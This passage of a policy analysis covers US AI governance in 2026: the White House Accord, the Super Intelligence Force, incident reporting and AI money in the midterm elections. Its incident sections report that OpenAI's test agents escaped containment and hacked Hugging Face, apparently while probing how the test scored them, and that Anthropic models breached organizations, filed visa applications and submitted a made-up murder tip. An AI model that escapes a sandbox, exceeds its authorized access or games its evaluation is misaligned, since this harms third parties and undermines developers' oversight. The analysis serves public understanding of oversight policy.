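Companies also had reasons to prefer clear rules to this arrangement. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the order as a "voluntary and phased approach", while model makers' reaction was muted, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. A statute could have specified which tests a model had to pass, how long officials could take, and how companies could appeal. Sacks and the others who telephoned Trump in May had wanted to avoid a licensing system, but by July OpenAI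 was waiting for the administration's approval to launch a model, with no defined tests, deadline or appeal process.

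## The AI agent incidents of summer 2026 and the voluntary White House Accord

The June order and the letter about Fable 5 both concerned what outsiders might do with a powerful model, but in July 2026 the danger came from models a company was still testing. OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed incidents of their own, and by September several of the industry's leaders wanted binding rules or a slower pace. Trump responded with a one-page voluntary agreement and a task force that had 120 days to write a report.

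### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards to measure how well its models could hack, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. The research group METR, which reviewed the incident at OpenAI's request, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

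The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Much of the work on Hugging Face took them 13 hours. A talented human hacker would typically need a couple of weeks, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*.

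METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, so they were acting outside their authority. The Commerce Department had left out this danger when it described CAISI's work in June 2025.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. When it asked proprietary AI models to help analyze the attack, their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used a Chinese model. About ten days after the intrusion, OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own models were behind the attack, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI published its first account on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

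Other AI executives soon demanded more detail. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions. The report came out on 26 August, with a 91-page analysis by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had asked the outside reviewers to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

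That limit matters because the first warning came much earlier. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that by 26 May OpenAI's models had reached the open internet during tests and an internal team had noticed. OpenAI admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the six weeks in which the company might have prevented the attack.

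### How long the government took to find out

Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, some as far back as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic then searched more of its old test records and found less serious cases in which Claude had interacted with real websites by mistake. In one case, a model that could not use a practice government form found the real website and submitted the form there.

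The State Department said an Anthropic model had sent it 20 nonimmigrant visa applications. The model used a public form and did not hack anything, and the department processed none of the applications. Another Claude model made up a tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted it to a website, where a spam filter caught it before detectives could read it. Anthropic said the model appeared to be producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

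| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When it told those affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 9–13 July 2026 | 20 July | About 21 July |
| Anthropic's models breach three organizations | From April 2026 | During a review that began in July | Public statement on 30 July |
| An Anthropic model submits visa applications | One in May 2026, 19 in an August | Late September 2026 | 8 October 2026 |
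| An Anthropic model submits a false murder tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October |

Sources differ on the year the visa applications were filed. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025, which would mean the government learned of them about 14 months later. MeriTalk (2026), citing the New York Times, dates all 20 to between May and August 2026. Even by MeriTalk's dates, the first application went unreported for about five months.

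OpenAI was quicker to contact the US government. One person familiar with the matter said the company had been in touch since learning of the breach. If that contact began on 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, it came 11 days after the attack started and eight weeks after OpenAI's models first reached the internet.

Anthropic took 72 days to find the false Philadelphia tip and another nine to tell the police. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident, as California's does, would have affected only those nine days. To shorten the first 72, a rule would have to make developers watch their agents more closely during tests. California's law might not have covered these incidents, because nobody was hurt and it is debatable whether any of them involved the kind of deception the law lists.

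The bigger problem for officials is that they learned most of this only because companies chose to tell them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, made this point in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* and urged Congress to find out when OpenAI had identified the breach and whether it had internal rules for reporting breaches. Biden's order might not have closed this gap, because its reporting requirement was not designed for accidents.

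### The companies ask for rules

In March 2025, OpenAI warned that state AI laws could undermine national security. It later supported the Illinois audit law, and on 9 September 2026 it called for mandatory national regulation, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The call came seven weeks after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack.

Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of new model development across the industry, and seeking international cooperation, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). A letter from AI company employees had a similar title, "Pacing the Frontier".

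Anthropic promised to bring in outside evaluators whatever its competitors did. It made no such promise about slowing down, which it thinks the field has to do together. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes one company's decisions to put safety ahead of speed from field-wide rules that prevent a race to the bottom. Anthropic had cited the same collective action problem in February to justify dropping its promise to pause.

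Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and said OpenAI would also bring in outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg instead implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's own delay of a model as evidence that companies could manage the risks themselves.

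These replies committed the executives to very little beyond the promise to admit evaluators. Musk and Zuckerberg had both phoned Trump in May, before he called off the signing of a voluntary order. Musk's three words of agreement are weak evidence that he would accept a law, although he might have changed his mind after the summer's incidents.

### Who would gain from a slower pace

Vance's question in Paris about who benefits when a dominant company asks for rules also applies to these proposals. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford auditors and compliance staff more easily than a new competitor. A general slowdown could help them more directly, because each could spend less on training its next model without losing customers to rivals.

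Those effects are also why antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over their alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The lawsuits don't establish that the companies agreed to anything, and publicly praising a rival's essay is very different from making a secret deal. But the legal risk gives developers a respectable reason to want legislation, because obeying a federal law together is much safer than privately agreeing to slow down.

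The argument over motives has focused on Anthropic, partly because a draft of the federal bill it wanted leaked to the press in September. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed conduct that he thought was hard to reconcile with the company's public warnings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi, recounts that the list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, the weakened Responsible Scaling Policy, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Calvin also objected to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its hacking incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a claim the company later withdrew.

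Amodei replied by listing choices that had lost Anthropic money or goodwill, including delaying Mythos, refusing the Pentagon's terms, supporting export controls and declining to sell to companies based in China. Zvi accepts this and doesn't think any of the choices was a scheme, although he suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing gives some support to Amodei. In it, the company warns investors that its public positions on AI could bring investigations, licensing restrictions and "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. Companies list unlikely risks in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that the government planned any of this.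 But after the Pentagon dispute and the June suspension, Anthropic had reason to think its advocacy could hurt its business.

Both sides can be right, since a company may sincerely fear an accident and also prefer rules it can easily afford. The charge of self-interest is more useful when aimed at a particular rule. A duty to report break-ins would do little to keep out small competitors, and state laws already exempt small developers from most of their requirements. An industry agreement to slow down deserves much more suspicion.

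### Trump's response and the Accord

Trump did not want a slowdown or a law. He repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for raising them, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Two days after Amodei's essay, Axios reported that Trump thought a strong, smart president was the only guardrail AI needed.

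On 29 September he invited the industry's leaders to lunch at the White House, where they discussed safety, growth and new data centers. Six of them then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Musk of xAI, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Brockman. Microsoft, which had joined the voluntary commitments of 2023, is not on the list.

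The Accord fits on one page. Each company agreed to put in place four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, watch for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and prevent models from hacking or getting into systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes them if they don't.
3. An independent outside auditor that checks the controls again.
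4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

This is a reasonable response to what went wrong at OpenAI. An internal team noticed in May that models were reaching the internet, but the company didn't act on the warning in time. A board committee that received such reports might have asked why the tests were continuing. The first layer could also shorten the long delays in finding incidents, which a reporting deadline alone would not do.

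The 2023 commitments were mostly about testing and securing models before release, while the Accord places more emphasis on companies' internal oversight. It also covers training, which is important because the Hugging Face attack involved models that OpenAI had not released. However, none of its four layers commits companies to report incidents to the government.

Neither agreement set a penalty for breaking it. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and described it as companies policing themselves. The Accord says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which the law firm Crowell & Moring thinks could raise antitrust concerns. A president's approval doesn't by itself exempt companies from antitrust law.

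The FTC might be able to enforce part of the Accord indirectly. If a company falsely claimed in public that an independent auditor had checked its controls, the FTC could sue it for deception. The FTC would struggle to enforce a promise as general as keeping models from entering systems in "unintended ways", because a company whose model caused another breach like the one at Hugging Face could still argue that it had tried to prevent it.

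Trump signed two legally binding documents that day, both executive orders that applied to federal agencies, not AI companies. One required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the other revamped a government website.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The three vice chairs are Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

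Hindustan Times lists Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth as members, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Treasury Secretary Bessent. David Sacks, who had talked Trump out of signing the first version of the June order, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, are outside participants. The group therefore includes officials who had taken AI's dangers seriously after Mythos and at least one influential opponent of federal review.

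Under its charter, as news organizations described it, the Force is to consider whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. Its report must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) says the group will recommend ways to improve the government's response, including through powers the government already has.

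The Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this started the 120 days. The deadline is therefore 12 February 2027. The members also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Bloomberg reported that a White House account of the meeting mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules.

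Putting model control on that list was a change from Commerce's June 2025 instructions to CAISI. After the summer's incidents, officials could no longer treat an American model acting against its developer's wishes as hypothetical.

### A demand without a penalty

The Force made its first demand of companies before it had adopted a charter. On 9 October, after Anthropic told the Force about the visa applications and other incidents, the Force's leaders said all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm, a process they called "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

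The statement cites no law requiring companies to report and specifies no consequences for refusing. It refers to a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading developers and says they are expected to "honor their obligations". If the memorandum is the Accord, it is unclear where the obligation to report comes from, since the Accord's four layers of control don't include reporting to the government. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) called the demand a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

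By contrast, Commerce's June letter to Anthropic threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The government had used legal force over a feared misuse of Anthropic's models, but it issued no comparable public order to OpenAI after its agents attacked another company.

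Anthropic's bad relations with the administration may be part of the explanation, but there is also a legal one. The June letter relied on export controls, and an accident in an American company's test is hard to describe as an export. Commerce also had a product to suspend in June, whereas the Hugging Face attack came mostly from an unreleased model.

Companies still have reasons to obey the October demand, because they need federal contracts and goodwill, and the June suspension showed how quickly officials could act. But a warning like this can discourage companies from looking for problems and reporting them. Anthropic received a public reprimand after it voluntarily searched old records, found the visa applications and reported them, while a competitor that had never searched its records had nothing to disclose. A rule requiring every developer to monitor its tests would treat them more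 equally.

Michael is responsible for building the system through which companies report breaches, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). He had defended the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, so Anthropic would send its most embarrassing information to a system run by one of its main opponents in government.

Clayton went further in an interview on 17 October. He said Americans want to know that "the government is the cop on the beat", and cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. He said a company could not blame an agent for acting alone: "If your product does that, you are responsible." He also said the government should stay informed without "holding people back".

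### Investigators and prosecutors

The FTC has more power over companies than the Force does, because it can demand documents and sue. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers.

Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. If so, the attack could explain only why the investigation continued or grew. Ferguson's two jobs are also awkward to combine, because as a leader of the Force he asks companies to report incidents promptly, while the agency he runs could use similar information against them.

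The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum dated 13 October and announced it on 5 November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists six functions, including setting enforcement priorities, coordinating cases, and advising on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". An official told ExecutiveGov (*DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*) that the department would also press companies to keep internal safeguards over how their systems behave.

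The new Justice Department group mainly targets foreign governments, criminal groups and fraudsters who misuse AI. Existing law covers such misuse better than it covers the summer's accidents, because federal hacking law generally punishes intentional break-ins, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack anyone. The group also took over the cases and staff of the department's earlier AI task force, which was created in January after Trump ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws. The same officials will therefore be responsible for prosecuting people who misuse AI and for suing states over their AI laws.

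| Measure | What it asks of AI companies | What it can compel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Accord | Four layers of control | Nothing by itself |
| The Super Intelligence Force | Immediate incident reports and repairs | Nothing by itself, although its members lead agencies that have legal powers |
| The FTC investigation | Information about their conduct | Documents and testimony; the FTC can also sue over deception |
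| The Justice Department's task force | Internal safeguards against misuse | Compliance with existing law, through prosecutions and civil suits |

### Why the incidents led to promises and a study

The Hugging Face attack had many features of a focusing event. It was sudden and public, the company responsible admitted it, and outside researchers confirmed important parts of the story. Legislators also had solutions available, since three states had already passed incident reporting laws. Unclear evidence is a much weaker excuse for inaction here than after the biology trial.

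The need for congressional approval does not explain the White House's choice of a voluntary accord either. Trump signed the Accord without a vote in Congress, and he could have tried to impose a reporting duty without one too. Biden had used the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers. A new duty might have faced a legal challenge, but the administration had accepted a similar risk in June when it stretched export law to cover Anthropic's models.

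The simplest explanation is that Trump didn't want a rule. In May, a person familiar with his thinking told Axios that he "just hates regulation", and he was still ruling out federal AI regulation after the summer's incidents.

Industry influence is harder to judge because the companies were asking for different things. OpenAI requested mandatory rules on 9 September, and 20 days later its president, Greg Brockman, signed an agreement that left legislation for later. Brockman may have accepted the most that Trump would offer, or OpenAI may have wanted credit for requesting a law more than it wanted the law. The public statements fit both explanations, and OpenAI's lobbying on actual bills would be better evidence.

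The limited harm also made a weak response politically easier. Hugging Face lost code and had to repair its systems, but nobody died, and most voters had probably never heard of the company. Aviation and car safety laws, by contrast, followed accidents whose victims the public could easily picture.

Clayton defends the administration by arguing that losing the lead would be more dangerous than moving quickly. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, according to Townhall. He said that falling behind would increase the threat from adversaries and that being first would leave the United States better able to deal with AI's dangers. Anthropic had similarly said after the Accord that "you can't do safety from second place", one of the statements Calvin criticized.

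This argument has some force against slowing down, but it is a poor argument against incident reporting. Reporting would take some staff time but would not stop a company from training its next model. A government that expects its lead to make AI safer also needs to know when American models escape their tests.

Taking 120 days to design a rule is easier to defend. A duty to report every mistake would make serious break-ins hard to find among false tips that a spam filter had already caught. Officials need to decide what counts as an incident, who receives the reports and how to keep details of unrepaired flaws secret. Clayton says he expects such arrangements to develop through dialogue, and he cites the risk models that the SEC and the Federal Reserve worked out with the financial industry.

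However, when financial companies talk to those two agencies, they know the agencies can demand records and impose penalties, but Clayton's Force has neither power. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, also said the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or was just public relations. PJ Media, a conservative site, complained that the October demand had no enforcement plan.

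The incidents changed what officials were willing to discuss. The July 2025 Action Plan placed no reporting duty on developers, but by October 2026 the head of Trump's task force was publicly considering one. If the task force recommends it in February, Trump could ask Congress for a law or try to impose the duty himself under the Defense Production Act.

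## Industry money, public opinion and the 2026 midterm elections

Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026, less than three weeks after Trump's task force adopted its charter. The vote was the first national test of two rival networks of political groups, one that wanted light regulation of AI and one that wanted stricter rules. AI had become steadily less popular over the previous year. The elections therefore give some evidence about two possible causes of federal policy, industry influence and pressure from voters.

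### What lobbying reports can show

Companies that lobby the federal government must report every quarter how much they spent and which subjects and bills they lobbied on. A rising total shows that a company is paying more attention to Washington but is poor evidence of influence. The reports don't divide the total by subject, so nobody can separate what Meta spent on AI rules from what it spent on taxes or children's online safety. They also don't record which side a company took, so OpenAI's entry would look the same whether it lobbied for or against a federal incident reporting law.

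The most important lobbying of 2026 may have cost very little. Trump called off the May signing of his AI order after private calls from David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and such calls would be hard to detect in quarterly totals of lobbying spending. Election spending is easier to track. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates, and federal law requires them to report what they spend for or against each candidate.

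### Two rival networks

Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). It supports Democrats through an arm called Think Big and Republicans through another called American Mission. A third arm, Building the Future, began running ads in October 2026 for candidates who favor data centers.

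Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tally of election filings, puts the network's fundraising at $80.8 million. Four donors gave more than nine-tenths of that. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them.

The network claimed at one point to have $140 million committed. But in its filing for 2025, Leading the Future reported raising $50.3 million and spending $11.0 million of it by the end of the year.

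The other network, Public First, started a few months later and wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has disclosed a $20 million gift to its parent nonprofit, Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network another $1 million, and that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. The company's gift can still free other funds for campaigns by covering the nonprofit's other work.

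Public First is also less open about its donors. Its Democratic and Republican arms had raised $29.2 million by 30 September, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*. About 80% of that came from Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its contributors. Leading the Future has a similar nonprofit, Build American AI, but most of its super PACs' money comes from people whose names are public.

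| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raised | $80.8 million, from filings | More than $80 million by 30 June, by its own count |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Reported spending for or against federal candidates | $37.3 million | $26.4 million by its two party arms |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Of those, elected | 41, with two races uncalled in early counts | 10 |

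The two middle rows differ because campaign filings of this kind cover only ads and similar spending on particular federal candidates, not staff, issue ads, or races for governor. The only source for more than half of Public First's $63 million is therefore the group itself.

Other groups were smaller. Meta's committees had spent $1.9 million by 22 June, according to the online tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that two Democratic operatives formed Guardrails Alliance in June to oppose Leading the Future, with support from union members and AI safety researchers.

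Political spending on AI was large for a single issue but not for an American election. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that the crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million and that Musk alone spent more than $445 million. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's method of building up a large fund, spending it against a few opponents, and supporting friendly candidates in both parties.

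### The Bores primary

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its main opponent. He was a Democratic member of New York's state assembly and a sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district was so Democratic that the primary on 23 June was the decisive contest.

Think Big spent $8.2 million against Bores. According to Citation Needed's figures, its network spent nothing opposing any other federal candidate. Newsday reported before the vote that Bores had warned the spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI.

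It also brought him a lot of help. Sledge's analysis of the filings puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million, which implies about $13 million from Public First. Others put Public First's share at $15 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives $19 million for all the super PACs that supported him on AI safety grounds. Even by the lowest estimate, his supporters in the AI fight outspent his opponents by more than 50%.

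Bores still lost, finishing second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. The result is hard to credit to Leading the Future, because Lasher had other advantages. He was Nadler's chosen successor, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Rogelberg writes that Lasher had been the favorite. The race was also the second most expensive House primary on record, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*, so one more set of ads may not have changed many minds.

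Leading the Future also gained little on policy. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, and promised much the same agenda as Bores. On the night he won, he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. On this view, Leading the Future could succeed without getting a friendlier member for Manhattan, as long as legislators elsewhere noticed what happened to a colleague who wrote an AI law without the industry's approval. This is plausible but hard to check, because the effect would mostly be bills that nobody introduced. Thirteen days after the primary, Illinois's governor signed a stricter law than New York's, but OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, so it is a weak test of whether the spending deters legislators.

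The contest did affect the network itself. After OpenAI employees objected, Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million. Ron Conway, an investor and the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. The same month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Wins and losses

Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, but the group mostly picked candidates who were already likely to win. It spent about $10 million on the general election, largely in safe seats. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. A group that backs incumbents in safe districts can have a nearly perfect record even if its money wins few votes.

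The largest exception was South Carolina, where the network spent about $5 million on Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Republicans the network supported in Montana and North Carolina also lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

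Public First had a worse record, with ten of its 17 candidates winning. Up to July it had lost only the Bores race, according to an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. But that month it announced $15 million for a dozen Republican members of Congress whom it considered supportive of AI security, and Republicans did very badly in November. Its winners included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written state AI laws. Both ran in a year that favored their party, but they will know more about the subject than most new members.

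Winning candidates didn't always agree with the people who had paid for their ads. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida, who then came out in favor of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Public First also ran ads for Donalds. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats who received the most help from Leading the Future, wants "federal guardrails". Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support, stressed innovation and competitiveness in his statement on AI, but he may already have held those views.

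Many of the ads were not about AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that an American Mission ad in Texas called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". If voters liked that ad, they were not endorsing a position on AI regulation, and Gober would have no reason to think they were.

### What the polls measured

Americans had become wary of AI well before the election. The polls below cover three separate questions: whether people think AI is harmful, whether they want a data center nearby, and how much the subject matters to them. The researchers who ran the August survey describe it in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Rogelberg reports the March and June findings.

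| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NBC News, March 2026 | Voters | Do AI's risks outweigh its benefits? | 57% said yes |
| Blue Rose Research, reported in June 2026 | More than 6,000 people | How important is AI among 39 issues? | 29th |
| Academic survey, August 2026 | 1,000 adults, nationally representative | Do you oppose data centers in your community? | 65% opposed them |
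| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | People voting in the midterms | Will AI harm society more than help it? | Two-thirds said yes |
| Same exit poll | Same | How much did AI and data centers matter in your vote for Congress? | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" |

*The questions are paraphrased from news reports.*

None of these results measures support for a particular safety law. Someone who thinks AI does more harm than good may worry about losing a job, what a chatbot tells their children, or an attack on a power grid. A legislator can't infer from the 57% that voters want developers to report incidents, although few would probably object.

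Politicians tend to respond more to how important voters consider an issue than to what position they hold on it. A voter who favors stricter AI rules but chooses a candidate based on grocery prices gives a legislator no reason to risk a fight with a well-funded opponent. In the Blue Rose survey, 28 issues ranked above AI in importance. If that was still true in November, a member of Congress could safely have ignored AI.

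It may not have been, since AI had also risen further in importance than any other issue in that survey, and the survey predates the attack on Hugging Face. But the exit poll's 56% doesn't show that AI had reached the top of the list, because voters can call any number of issues a major factor without ranking them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that more than half of voters in the network's own exit poll called data centers a major factor, but that other issues were more crucial. A Marquette poll in Wisconsin also found strong opposition to data centers, but the issue ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

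Accounts differ on what the 56% were asked. Most say the NBC question covered AI and data centers together, but *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports the same percentages as answers about data centers alone.

### The November result

Democrats won both chambers. According to Lau and colleagues, as of 1 December they held at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three not yet assigned, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, their first majority since 2011.

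On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers and approved all but one. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Some measures banned data centers or paused their construction, some limited energy use, and others only advised officials to act. Trackers' counts differ slightly (NDTV Profit reports 43 cities), but in every count the industry lost almost everywhere.

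The August survey offers some support for the idea that anger about AI gave Democrats their victory. Among people who opposed data centers, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican, and opposition still predicted a Democratic vote after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But a single survey can't show whether people opposed data centers before they favored a candidate. Some may have turned against data centers because the candidate they already liked was campaigning against them.

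Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. Nazzaro and Frazin write that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy were voters' top concerns. CBS News found that most Republicans also opposed a data center in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections anyway. AI and data centers were probably one of several factors that helped Democrats in some close races, particularly in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown attacked his opponent over tax breaks for data centers.

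### Electricity, land and jobs

The August survey asked people to explain in their own words why they opposed data centers. The researchers report these reasons:

| Reason | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Harm to the environment, such as water use | 28% |
| Noise and other effects on quality of life | 15% |
| Distrust of AI and the AI industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

The shares citing the three local complaints add up to four times the share that expressed distrust of AI, though some people may have given more than one reason. Distrust of AI is also a broad category. One person in it wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it widely, which is close to a frontier safety argument, but others may have disliked the companies.

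A town's ban on data centers does not address the theft of model weights or the risk of an agent escaping a test, because the developer can build elsewhere and train the same model. Such bans could slow frontier AI a little if enough places adopted them, but analysts cited by The Free Press Journal thought that projects might move to other states and that demand for computing would not necessarily fall.

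The votes on data centers may also reflect broader views about AI. CBS News found that people who thought AI did more harm than good opposed data centers, while people who thought it would help society were more open to them. Data centers are also among the few parts of the AI industry that voters can see and towns can vote on. Nobody could vote for or against the testing of frontier models. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, argues that data centers stand for wider fears, which he lists as losing jobs, rising energy prices and the corrupting power of technology companies. The absence of frontier security from his list is telling, because he has every reason to look for support for it in the result.

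Some winning candidates connected data centers with the dangers of AI itself. William Lawrence, elected to the House from Michigan, campaigned mainly against local data centers and also called for a pause in AI development, according to Crowell & Moring. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won easily, spoke on election night about technology executives who warn of human extinction while building bunkers for themselves. Voters who were mainly angry about their power bills may therefore have elected people who want to restrict frontier models.

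### Did money or voters move policy?

The elections are evidence that campaign spending does not reliably produce the AI policy a group wants. Leading the Future's main goal was a federal law overriding state AI rules, but Congress had not passed one by the end of November, more than a year after the group launched. The candidates it helped felt free to disagree with it. Public First spent a similar amount and did not get a frontier safety statute either.

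But the two sides needed different things from Congress. A bill can be stopped at many points, so a group that opposes regulation can succeed by persuading a fairly small number of people to do nothing. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, made a similar point after the election, saying that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Forty-one sympathetic or grateful senators could help block a bill, even if few of them owed their seats to the group. Leading the Future also finished with just over $20 million in the bank and plans to spend in 2028.

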